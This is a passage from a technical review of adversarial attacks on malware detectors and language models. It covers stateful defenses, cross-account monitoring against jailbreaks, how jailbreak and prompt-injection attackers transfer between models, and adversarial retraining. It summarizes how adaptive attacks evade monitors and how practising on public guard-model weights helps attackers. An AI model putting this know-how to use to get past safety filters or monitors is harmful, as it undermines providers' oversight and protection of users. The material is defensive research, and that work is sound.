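In the first, $d_{\min}$ is the number of features that differ between the new submission and the most similar earlier one, and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between programs in the training data. Near-copies get a high score. In the second, $m_{\max}$ is the largest number of features the new submission shares with any earlier one, and $\bar{m}$ is the training average. This covers an attacker who adds many harmless features to make each version look different, because all the versions still share the core features the malware needs.

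Other scores rise when a program has unusually many features or when an autoencoder reconstructs it badly. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its training examples and rebuild them, so it tends to make larger errors on inputs unlike those examples. A small model combines all the scores and decides whether an attack is in progress. If so, MalProtect returns the verdict "malware", and the attacker can't easily tell that a separate defense produced it.

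Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two Android datasets and one Windows dataset, using six classifiers that already had their own defenses. When the attacker knew the training data, MalProtect cut the highest average evasion rates from 84% to 13%, from 94% to 5% and from 91% to 6%. It detected the attacks after about six, six and two queries respectively. Three earlier stateful defenses, adapted from other fields, still allowed average evasion rates of 19% to 71%. An attack designed with full knowledge of MalProtect did little better than the others on the two Android datasets.

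This result is encouraging, but much of MalProtect's success may come from recognizing strange inputs one at a time, which a stateless filter could also do. On every dataset, the score that most influences MalProtect's decisions compares the autoencoder's error on the latest submission with its errors on the training data, and does not use the query history. Running MalProtect without the history would show how much the history adds.

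The adaptive attack was also a fairly weak test, since Rashid and Such designed its strategy by hand. A trained agent might do better, as REPLICANT did against DRMD, but REPLICANT's results don't test this because none of its seven targets kept a query history. The result could be close, since MalProtect took between two and seven queries to detect attacks and REPLICANT averaged 3.6 queries with a matched surrogate. All of MalProtect's results also come from edited feature vectors, not working programs.

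MalProtect would also be hard to run at scale. At a service that receives a million files a day, a history of 10,000 files covers about 14 minutes. Checking that history took MalProtect at most 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per submission. Because the time grows in proportion to the history, checking a full day's files would take 40 to 60 seconds per submission unless the defender used faster hardware or a better search method. The false alarm rate stayed close to that of the underlying classifier, but at least 10% of the queries in that test were attacks. Rashid and Such did not test attack-free traffic, which most services receive most of the time.

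### Attackers and defenses that both learn

According to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), active defenses are necessary but not sufficient against verdict-based attacks. These defenses respond to probing by rejecting suspicious queries or giving misleading replies.

Their argument for necessity starts from the fact that a deployed classifier normally stays the same between updates and answers every query truthfully. An attacker can therefore query it repeatedly to locate its decision boundary, where one verdict changes to another, and then search along the boundary for the best attack. They prove that the classifier can prevent one leading attack on image classifiers, HSJA, from doing this only if its answers sometimes depend on earlier queries.

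An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can learn to evade an active defense with fixed rules, because the defense is part of the environment the attacker trains in. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that the defense must also keep learning.

The experiments used image classifiers, not malware or language models. In each of 100 test attempts, the attacker had 5,000 queries to find a picture that looked almost like one image but received the label of another. The two images were about 20 units apart in straight-line distance between their pixel values, and an attempt succeeded if the attacker got within 3 units of the first. The standard attacks, HSJA and BAGS, ran with their usual settings. In the adaptive versions, a reinforcement learning agent adjusted the settings during the attack.

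The active defense used a learned measure of similarity to check whether a query was close to the last known attack query. If so, it returned the classifier's second choice of label. The fixed version kept the cutoff for "close" constant, and the adaptive version set it with reinforcement learning. The next table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Blacklight is an earlier stateful defense that compares the queries of all users.

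| Defense | BAGS, standard | BAGS, adaptive | HSJA, standard | HSJA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blacklight | 0% | 98% | 15% | 78% |
| Active, fixed | 0% | 93% | 7% | 85% |
| Active, trained by reinforcement learning | 0% | 30% | 0% | 2% |
| Both sides learning, attacker's best result | – | 5% | – | 23% |

Blacklight stopped standard BAGS completely but adaptive BAGS hardly at all. A smaller query budget would have helped less than one might expect. With no active defense, adaptive BAGS reached an average distance of 1.26 units after 1,000 queries, and the next 4,000 queries reduced it only to 0.49.

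Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that adversarial training did not replace an active defense. Without an active defense, both adaptive attacks still succeeded every time against an adversarially trained classifier, though they usually needed more queries to get equally close. The learned defense did far better and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than about a third of a percentage point. When both the attacker and the defense were learning, the attacker's best success rate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was 36%.

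A defense that has learned to stop one attacker may still fail against another. OARS, an earlier adaptive attack, succeeded in 50% of attempts when it used HSJA against a defense trained against other attackers. After the defense trained against OARS, its success rate fell to 5%. A defender therefore has to keep finding new attackers to train against.

The experiments give stronger support to the claim that fixed defenses are insufficient than to the claim that active ones are necessary. The proof of necessity concerns an attack that moves smoothly through the space of possible images, and programs and sentences don't change smoothly. It also assumes that the attacker can keep sending queries. The argument against fixed rules depends only on the learning loop, so it should apply to malware detectors and language models too. The small effect on ordinary users is less certain to carry over.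 About half of the queries in the experiments belonged to an attack, a far larger share than a real service would see, and only one attack took place at a time. Misleading replies would also be riskier in a language model, because an honest user who got one by mistake might act on it.

### Who can see the queries

Monitoring works only where the defender receives the queries, and the maker of an antivirus product often doesn't. Song and colleagues installed free versions of three commercial products on their own virtual machines and sent all network traffic to a simulator, so their probing never reached the makers' servers. Time limited them more than any rule about queries, because a scan could take seconds or minutes, and they tested these products on 1,000 files instead of 5,000. An attacker with such a copy has no account to lose and can practise against all of the real product except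 any checks that run on the maker's servers.

A company that hosts a language model can detect and stop repeated probing much more easily than an antivirus maker whose detector runs on users' computers, because every query passes through the company's servers. It can link queries by account, payment details or network address, suspend accounts, and search its records for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak. An antivirus maker gains some of these advantages by moving detection to its own servers.

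A developer that releases a model's weights cannot limit or monitor queries to copies that other people run. Anyone can also inspect the model's internals and retrain it to stop refusing. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own service, but attackers can practise on an exact copy elsewhere. The filters Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard also have public weights, so if a hosted service relies on one of them, attackers can practise on an exact copy of that part of its defenses.

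### Monitoring language models across accounts

Hosted services don't yet make full use of this advantage. Sabolić and colleagues describe the main filters of Anthropic, Google and other providers as judging each request or conversation by itself. Some smaller classifiers keep a record of each user's requests. Anthropic has also published wider monitoring methods. Clio groups millions of conversations by topic so that analysts can find patterns of use, and a second method, from 2025, summarizes individual users' activity to flag possible harm.

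Much recent research on stateful monitoring concerns misuse that a person spreads over many requests, each harmless by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests for this with questions that weak models without safety training find difficult and that stronger, safety-trained models consistently refuse. An attacker therefore gains by combining the two kinds of model. Detectors that looked at one prompt at a time missed this misuse, while defenses that follow a user's stream of queries "show promise".

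Detecting repeated jailbreak attempts requires a somewhat different monitor, because the requests resemble one another and may come from many accounts. Text is harder to compare than malware features, since an attacker can reword a prompt completely without changing its meaning. Similarity between prompts is also weaker evidence of an attack, because thousands of honest users may ask a language model nearly the same thing.

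Sabolić and colleagues tested a monitor that deals with both problems by grouping queries according to meaning and then judging each group. A separate model turns every query *x* into a list of numbers $e(x)$, with similar lists for queries on similar subjects. The query joins the group *k* whose average $\mu_k$ it matches best, provided that

$$\cos\big(e(x), \mu_k\big) \ge 0.6$$

where the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If no group is close enough, the query starts a new one. Once a group has five members, a second language model reads a sample of them and decides whether together they amount to an attack. If it decides that they do, the monitor blocks the group and every later query that joins it.

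Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded on 77% of the requests and PAIR on 80% against an ordinary filter that judged each query alone. Adding the monitor cut these rates to 0% and 9%. The figures count every harmful request that got through, whether or not the model gave a useful answer, but they are still good evidence that monitoring can stop attacks that depend on thousands of similar queries. However, attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time and could also make it block more ordinary users.

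Even without an attack, the monitor blocked 3.5% of ordinary queries, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone. At a service with a million queries a day, the monitor would wrongly block about 35,000 queries, and the filter alone about 3,500. If one query in 1,000 belonged to an attack and the monitor caught every one, fewer than 3% of its blocks would be correct. Malware detection has the same base rate problem, but it is worse here because one wrong decision about a group also affects everyone who later asks about the same subject.

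Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models with written instructions, and suggest that better instructions could lower the false alarm rate. They measured false alarms on public collections of chats, which may differ from a provider's real traffic, and did not measure the cost of running the monitor. Their monitor used only the text of the queries. A provider could combine it with account information, for example by treating a group of similar queries more seriously if they came from newly opened accounts. It could also send suspicious groups to a slower review before blocking anyone.

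## Transfer to detectors and models the agent never trained on

When probing the real target would get an attacker's accounts suspended, the attacker has to practise on a surrogate. How much that practice helps depends on how well the results transfer to the target. In sample transfer, the attacker edits a file until the surrogate passes it, then submits the same file to the target. In policy transfer, the attacker trains an agent on the surrogate, then runs it against the target, where it can react to the target's responses.

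Sample transfer works only if the two models make mistakes in the same places. An agent usually stops editing as soon as the surrogate passes the file, so the file may be only just across the surrogate's decision boundary. A small difference in the target's boundary can then leave the file on the malicious side. In policy transfer, the agent can make another edit and try again, so it needs to know roughly which edits help, but not exactly where the boundary lies.

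### Finished files on unfamiliar detectors

The early malware studies measured only sample transfer, and trained agents did poorly. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues uploaded their edited files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Before editing, a median of 54 out of 65 engines flagged files from the general malware collection. The agent's edits brought this down to 26, but random edits brought it down to 16. Random edits also reduced detections more on the Virut family (by 36.5 engines, against 32 for the agent's edits), about as much on ransomware (35 against 36) and slightly less on BrowseFox adware (28 against 31).

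What the agent learned about its own target apparently helped little against other detectors. The large falls in detection are also hard to interpret. VirusTotal doesn't run the vendors' full products, and the 2018 software often broke the programs it edited, so some engines may have passed files that no longer worked.

Song and colleagues found that transfer varied widely between detectors. More than 80% of the files that fooled one of their research detectors, EMBER or MalConv, also fooled the other, although EMBER uses extracted features and MalConv reads raw bytes. Transfer between these two and the commercial engines was under 7%. The test in which they removed edits one at a time suggests that transfer depended more on shared weaknesses than on shared design. Content added at the end of the file accounted for most of the evasion of both research detectors, while the commercial engines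 were sensitive to details such as the number of sections. Transfer was relatively high between two commercial engines that both appeared to use machine learning and to rely on the section count.

*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* compares three attackers that practised on EMBER. The table shows how often their files evaded EMBER, MalConv and eight leading antivirus engines on VirusTotal.

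| Attacker | EMBER | MalConv | Antivirus engines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 76.12% | 60.1% | 2.61% |
| Trained agent | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| Random edits | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |

MAB-Malware kept about four fifths of its success when its files were tested on MalConv, compared with about one fifth for the trained agent. Both had the same surrogate and target, so transfer must also depend on the edits. MAB-Malware reuses content that has worked before, which probably helped because both detectors respond to added content.

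Random edits beat both trained attackers on every antivirus engine. There are two possible reasons, though nobody tested either. It may be that a trained agent stops once EMBER classifies the file as benign, while a random attacker fails more often and so accumulates more edits of different kinds. Or it may be that the random attacker more often used the import edit, which broke a third of the programs in the functionality test.

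Kozák and Jureček (2023), in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, tested five attack tools on ten leading antivirus products (they list nine, because two from the same company gave identical results). Random edits again beat the trained agent. They then ran the files that each product still detected through a second tool. The best pair of tools had an average evasion rate of 15.9%, over a third higher than random edits alone and about seven times as high as MAB-Malware alone. Part of this gain comes from having a second attempt after the product detects the first.

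Optimizing a file more thoroughly against the surrogate can make it transfer less well. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks refining a file over many steps tended to overfit the surrogate, while files from a simpler attack transferred better.

Commercial products can be vulnerable to transferred attacks even though transfer rates to them are low. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Gmail's malware classifier depended in part on a single neural network that was vulnerable to transferred files with only a few bytes changed.

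### The trained agent on unfamiliar detectors

McFadden and colleagues measured both kinds of transfer across all 1,764 of REPLICANT's pairings, using the same agents, edits and surrogates. For sample transfer, they submitted the apps that had evaded the surrogate to the target. For policy transfer, REPLICANT attacked the target directly, with its usual limit of 20 submissions per app.

| How surrogate and target differ | Policy transfer | Sample transfer |
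|---|---|---|
| Training data only (matched) | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Training period | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Classifier design | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| All three | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| All pairings | 78.8% | 43.3% |

Even in the matched pairings, about 40% of the finished apps failed. The two detectors differed only in the apps they were trained on, but that was enough to shift the boundary for many apps. The agent could usually recover by trying again.

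The agent transferred better to a new classifier design than to new features. When the features stay the same, each edit still changes the target's input in the way the agent learned, and only the decision boundary has moved. When the features change, some edits don't change the target's input at all. Transfer was worst in pairings that involved RAMDA, which has 379 features, while the other two feature spaces have 10,000 and 11,912. An agent trained on RAMDA's features had learned about only a small part of what a detector with more features measures. For 92.5% of apps, an agent trained on RAMDA's features evaded detectors that used the same features, so the poor transfer doesn't show that those features are robust.

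McFadden and colleagues conclude that knowledge of how to evade detection transfers better than evasive samples do. Part of the difference seems to come from the number of tries. Over all pairings, the random attacker, with 20 submissions per app, evaded the target on 59.4% of apps, compared with 43.3% for REPLICANT's finished apps, which were submitted once each. Repeated tries without learning would therefore account for about 16 of the 35.5 points between sample and policy transfer, and the learned policy for the other 19. Policy transfer also needed about three queries on average to overtake sample transfer, so the agent's first submissions were no better than the finished apps.

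Feedback from the wrong model can be worse than no feedback. EvadeDroid, an earlier Android attack that had to rely on the surrogate's confidence scores, got 69.7% of apps past the target detector when the surrogate matched the target, but only 56.6% across all pairings, slightly less than choosing actions at random.

DRMD was the hardest detector to transfer to. When design, features and training period all differed, REPLICANT evaded it on 41.1% of apps, and finished apps evaded it only 4.2% of the time. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to DRMD's training by reinforcement learning, which makes its boundary the least like the others'. The matched pairings support this explanation, since an agent trained on another DRMD detector usually succeeded. DRMD's unusual training therefore made its weaknesses harder to find for agents trained on other designs, but did not remove them. But DRMD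 also resisted random edits far better than the other detectors did, and random edits don't depend on a surrogate, so it is probably harder to evade in general.

If the same mechanisms operate in language models, blocking known jailbreak prompts should stop attackers who replay them, but not an attacker that carries over a learned strategy and writes new prompts. Safeguards with similar designs should also share weaknesses, so a prompt that gets past one will often get past another.

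### Fixed prompts on other language models

Jailbreak prompts written for one model have long worked when replayed on others. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites an early attack whose prompts, optimized against two open models, succeeded over 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1 and over 85% on GPT-3.5. It also explores whether defenders could exploit transfer by using small models to detect prompts that would jailbreak a large one. In *GUARD* (2025), which tests whether models follow safety guidelines, role-play scenarios written for one model succeeded about 75% of the time on others based on Llama.

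The leading closed models now resist transferred jailbreak prompts better than open models do. *JailBound* (2026) replayed prompts found on one Qwen2.5 model, which succeeded on average 44% of the time on five other Qwen2.5 models and 35% on four Llama models. Success was lowest on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's Gemini models fell between those and the open models. The higher success rate on Qwen models than on Llama models fits the prediction that similar models fail alike, but it is weak evidence, because rates varied widely within each family and some models may be easier to jailbreak in general. As in the malware studies, the prompts optimized most aggressively against the source model seemed to transfer less well.

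Angell, Brinkmann and He tested the effect of similarity more directly. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), they ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from three families and compared all 380 pairings. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly inside its network. Writing $G_a$ and $G_b$ for the resulting sets of neighboring pairs in models *a* and *b*, the similarity is

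$$m(a,b) = \frac{|G_a \cap G_b|}{|G_a \cup G_b|}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the two models agree on every neighbor and 0 if they agree on none. Transfer was measured by how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

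The correlation between model similarity and jailbreak transfer could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks then transferred better from the imitator to the original. This is good evidence that similarity itself increases transfer. It also means that a model can pick up another's weaknesses without being trained on any of its harmful answers.

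"Built alike" has to be defined narrowly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order. For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they measured how often each model answered instead of refusing.

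| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | A reliable prompt stays reliable | The best attack template stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

*A reliable prompt is one that the model answers at least nine times in ten.*

Two models trained on the same data by the same method had noticeably different weaknesses if they came from separate pretraining runs. Even repeating a run with the same random seed raised the correlation only to 0.844. The matched malware detectors similarly had the same design but failed on different apps. Two products built on one pretrained model are therefore much more likely to share jailbreaks than two models that share only their training data and method. The data did explain about half the variation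 in overall failure rates.

Differences between runs still give a defender only modest protection. Suppose an operator shows each prompt to two models and an attack succeeds only if both answer it. If the models respond independently once the prompt is fixed, the chance that both answer a randomly chosen prompt is

$$P(\text{both answer}) = m_a m_b + r\,s_a s_b$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the models' average answer rates, $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations of those rates across prompts, and *r* is the correlation. With averages and standard deviations of 30%, two unrelated models would both fail on 9% of prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run would both fail on 17.9%, models from separate runs on the same data on 16.3%, and models with different data on 16.0%.

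These models had at most a billion parameters and shared an architecture and a method of safety training. Safeguards that differ more may overlap less, just as DRMD overlapped less with the other malware detectors. The automated judge also missed many refusals, although human labels on four of the models confirmed that separate runs differ.

### Finished prompts from trained attackers

Training an attacker on one model doesn't clearly make its finished prompts work better on other models. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes an attacker that adapts to one target during the attack. Its prompts for 200 harmful requests succeeded on other models 7.5% to 29.0% of the time across three model pairings. An attacker that made repeated attempts without adapting did equally well in one pairing, and 4.5 and 6.5 percentage points worse in the other two. With 200 requests, chance could easily explain gaps of that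 size.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks it found against each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they take as evidence that the agent had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. They also tested held-out versions of GPT with attacks from GPT-Red's training. These attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so an old model may remain exposed to attacks developed against its successors.

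### Trained attackers on new models

Several recent studies ran a trained attacker itself on models it had not trained against. The clearest result is for prompt injection, where *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a small open model to attack a version of GPT-5.6, then used it on six other models without further training. It had some success against all six. Before attack training, the small model never succeeded against five of them, and it succeeded against the sixth only 0.2% of the time given ten attempts. The training therefore almost certainly produced a strategy that worked on other models.

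*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) makes a similar comparison for jailbreaks. The attacker is a small bandit network that chooses which request and which tactic to combine, and a separate language model writes the prompt. Researchers trained the network against one open model for 10,000 attempts, then ran it against another for 5,000 without retraining. One version favored exploring new combinations, and another favored repeating successful ones. The baseline, WildTeaming, combines requests and tactics at random.

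| New target | Version | Trained on this target | Trained on the other model | Random combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Exploring | 36.3% | 31.2% | 25.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Repeating | 56.7% | 55.5% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploring | 15.5% | 18.4% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Repeating | 45.0% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The transferred attacker beat random combinations every time and achieved between 56% and 119% of the success rate of an attacker trained on the target. These percentages slightly overstate how well the attacker transfers, because the figures for training on the target include early attempts, when the bandit had learned little, while the transferred attacker started fully trained. This may explain how it beat an attacker trained on Llama itself. The largest loss came when the version that repeats successful combinations moved from the weaker model to the better-defended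 one.

Practising against several models seems to help an agent transfer to new ones. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) compares several trained attackers on unfamiliar models and attributes Jailbreak-R1's strong results to its training against varied targets. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a fixed model did well mainly against that model and were more likely to rely on a single kind of attack. REPLICANT trained against only one surrogate at a time, so its results may understate how well an agent with more varied practice would transfer.

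Nobody appears to have published a comparison like REPLICANT's for jailbreak agents, one that measures both kinds of transfer with the same trained agent and surrogates as the models grow less alike. The bandit study covers two models and gives no rates for replayed prompts. Its attacker also seems to have received no feedback from the new target, so the study tests whether a strategy carries over but not whether the agent can correct it. The malware finding that feedback helps so much therefore has no direct counterpart yet, although search attacks on language models certainly benefit from feedback.

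### Blocking known attacks

Defense evaluations support the prediction that blocking known prompts is not enough. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for a small model trained to resist only a fixed set of attacks. Other fixed attacks still succeeded against it 26.0% of the time, and an adaptive search succeeded 50.0% of the time. Training on examples from an automated red team cut these rates to 4.19% and 17.5%, which left the adaptive search about four times as successful as the fixed attacks.

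*Active Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that keeps training while its target learns to resist. Most models fine-tuned on prompts from other attack methods still let through more than 30% of this attacker's prompts, while a model fine-tuned on this attacker's prompts blocked the other methods' attacks. By contrast, *Stable-GFlowNet* reports that Rainbow Teaming, which works from a fixed grid of topics and styles, did poorly against models trained on similar material. Blocking known attacks can therefore stop an attacker with a fixed repertoire.

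## Retraining on attacks, from malware classifiers to refusal training

In adversarial training, defenders retrain a model on successful attacks and hope it will also resist attacks that were not in its training data. Refusal training applies much the same idea to language models.

In an early test on malware in 2018, Anderson and colleagues saved the 1,543 files that evaded a detector while their ransomware agent was training. They added these to the detector's 100,000 training files and retrained it. The agent's evasion rate on 200 test files was 12% against the original detector and 8% against the retrained one, a difference of about eight files that could be due to chance. The agent had trained only against the original detector, so this was not an adaptive attack.

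When Anderson and colleagues inspected the edited files, they also found that the software library used for editing had left marks, such as unusual section names. All the edited files in the new training data were malware, so the detector could improve its score by learning to recognize these marks. It would then catch malware edited with that library, miss malware edited with another, and perhaps flag harmless programs edited with the first. A defender could guard against this by running harmless files through the same library and adding them to the training data, labeled as harmless.

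### One round or many

McFadden and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\phi(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is a file from the training data, *y* is its correct label, and $f_\phi$ is the detector with adjustable parameters $\phi$. The set $\Delta(x)$ contains every version of the file that the attacker can make with their capability set. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the detector is badly wrong. The attacker solves the inner part of the formula by finding the version of each file that fools the detector most, and the defender solves the outer part by choosing parameters that keep the average loss low on those versions.

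For real software, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the defender approximates the solution with an attack tool. The most damaging version of a file depends on $\phi$, so the solution changes whenever the detector does. A defender who trains on a fixed set of attacks has approximated the solution only for the old detector. Generating new attacks after every retraining keeps the approximation up to date but takes more computation.

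Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. For each of three malware families, they attacked a detector with the bandit tool MAB-Malware, retrained the detector on the successful attacks, and either stopped there or repeated the cycle until the tool found no new successful attacks. The table shows how often the tool then evaded each detector, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

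| Malware family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% (16) | 6.3% (932) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% (31) | 45.3% (80) | 1.9% (3,118) |
| DCRat | 96.0% (16) | 90.0% (60) | 0% |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but almost useless for DCRat. The tool found 155 new evasive DCRat files in each of three rounds and then none, so a defender who gave up after two rounds would have concluded that retraining didn't work.

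The near-zero results are less certain than they look. Each family had only 250 malicious files for training, validation and testing together, and the percentages imply that about 50 of these were for testing. If so, Strab's 1.9% is a single file, and a result of zero is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. Jurečková and colleagues also used the same tool to harden the detectors and to test them, so the detectors may have learned patterns specific to that tool, a danger that Anderson and colleagues described.

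### Hardening part of a commercial antivirus

Repeated rounds of retraining have also worked on a commercial model. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model that a well-known antivirus uses to read sandbox reports, which list the files, Windows settings, commands and outside functions that a program used while it ran. Their method, AutoRobust, trains a reinforcement learning agent to edit the reports until the model misclassifies them, then retrains the model on both the edited and the original reports. They repeated this 15 times.

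The agent may add any kind of entry to a report, because malware can always open an extra file. It may also replace most entries, since malware can usually use a different file name. It may not remove entries or replace the outside functions, because either could break the program. It may make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes per report, which is a generous limit because the average report has about 1,000 entries.

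Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened two versions of the model, one that separates malware from harmless programs and one that also names the malware's family. The table shows the agent's success rate against each.

| Version of the model | Changes allowed | Not hardened | Gradient-based training | AutoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | 1,000 | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Malware or harmless | 2,000 | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
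| Names the family | 1,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Names the family | 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The paper summarizes this as a fall from about 100% to about 0% within several rounds, but only the version that names families started near 100%. Accuracy on unedited reports stayed at about 99% for both versions.

The result is more convincing than the one from 2018 because the final test used a new agent, trained from scratch against the hardened model. That agent could fill a report with entries typical of harmless programs, so it did not have to leave the same marks as earlier agents. The hardened model also seems to have learned something sensible, since the version that names malware families came to rely most on the outside functions, the one kind of entry the agent couldn't replace.

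Gradient-based training, the standard method for images, hardly helped. As with retraining Android detectors on altered feature vectors, much of the training is on attacks that no real program could carry out.

AutoRobust edits reports rather than programs, because rerunning real malware after every edit would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for the reports. The researchers confirmed by hand, on a few examples, that working malware could make the same changes. The shortcut is reasonable for a defender, who needs only realistic reports to train on. A bigger limitation is that the malware came from three families and ran without a network connection.

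### What the theorem guarantees

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects robustness with reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 if it evades the model within its limit of changes and 0 if it doesn't. Call the model *p*-robust if it withstands the attack with probability *p*. The theorem states that a model is *p*-robust if and only if the best possible policy $\pi^*$ has an expected reward of $1 - p$:

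$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] = 1 \cdot \Pr(\text{evasion}) + 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{no evasion}) = 1 - p$$

The proof is short because the average of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the share of attempts that earn 1. The theorem doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to any detector. It is useful mainly because it lets researchers use a reinforcement learning agent to try to estimate how robust a model is.

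The difficulty is that the theorem concerns the best possible policy, and a defender has only the policy that training happened to find. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious reports and the best policy could get 30 of them past the model. Its expected reward is 0.03, so the model is 0.97-robust. If the defender's own agent finds only 10 of those 30, the defender will measure a reward of 0.01 and think that the model is 0.99-robust. Since no agent can beat the best policy, an agent with an average reward of *v* proves only that

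$$p \le 1 - v$$

An agent's measured success rate sets an upper limit on robustness, while a defender wants a lower limit. A success rate of zero gives only $p \le 1$, where $p$ is robustness, and that is true of every model. It is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the agent is good at finding attacks. For the Android detector DRMD, random edits put the upper limit at 0.83, but REPLICANT's attacks put it below 0.1.

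The guarantee also covers only the listed capability set. An attacker who gains a new edit can always ignore it, so the best policy's expected reward can rise but never fall. In the example, a new edit that hides another 600 reports would cut the model's robustness from 0.97 to 0.37. Researchers can't derive the size of such a loss from the theorem, so they have to measure it.

### Hardening with a broad or a narrow attacker

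McFadden and colleagues tested how much the choice of training attacker matters. They hardened seven Android detectors in 15 rounds, using either REPLICANT or APG as the attacker. APG is an earlier attack that greedily adds the code fragments that lower the detector's score the most. Both attackers had full access to the detector, because a defender can give a training attacker every advantage. In each round, a new REPLICANT agent trained against the current detector, and every distinct evasive app it produced during training went into the detector's training data.

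They then attacked all the hardened detectors with both methods. The table shows average success rates.

| Hardened with | Attacked by REPLICANT | Attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, hardening with REPLICANT gave better protection even against APG, but results varied widely between detectors. After hardening with APG, the random forest detector let through only 7.8% of APG's apps but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. A defender who tested it only against APG would have thought the problem nearly solved.

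McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. APG makes the same choices every time and uses a small part of the capability set, while an agent that is still learning tries many different combinations, and every one that works becomes a training example. The number of examples may have helped too. With a fixed training budget, REPLICANT almost stopped finding new evasive apps after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the budget every five rounds.

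Broad training didn't always protect against a different attacker. After hardening with REPLICANT, HCC, one of the seven detectors, let through 18.2% of REPLICANT's apps but 51.2% of APG's. It let through slightly fewer of APG's apps after hardening with APG.

Hardening also made the detectors less accurate at first. McFadden and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score on unedited apps was 80.4 out of 100 without hardening, 77.3 after hardening with APG and 74.8 after hardening with REPLICANT. SecSVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8, while the random forest lost 1.5 points. Over three years the order reversed because the hardened detectors lost accuracy slightly more slowly, but by then all the detectors were doing badly.

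### When the attacker gains new edits

Capability drift is the growth of an attacker's capabilities beyond those the defender trained against. To measure its effect, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors against only half of the available code fragments. They then gave the attackers the same half and added the rest in five steps.

REPLICANT evaded the detectors hardened against it on 8.7% of apps with the original half and 91.3% with the full set. For detectors hardened with APG, the evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Broad training therefore kept some advantage at every step, but the advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

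This is the most important malware result for anyone who trains a language model on known attacks. The new fragments, like the old ones, were pieces of harmless apps that the attacker could transplant into malware, yet most of the protection disappeared. The detectors had apparently learned to discount particular fragments, not that adding harmless code doesn't make a malicious app harmless.

### Retraining as malware changes

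Detectors also need updates because ordinary malware and harmless apps change. McFadden and colleagues compared several update schedules over three years. In a regular update, the detector trains each month on 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because it classified them with low confidence. Their own schedule adds to each update a round of REPLICANT attacks based on that month's malware. The next table shows average F1 scores and REPLICANT's success rates, with and without full access to the detector.

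| Schedule | F1 score | Success, full access | Success, label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates or hardening | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
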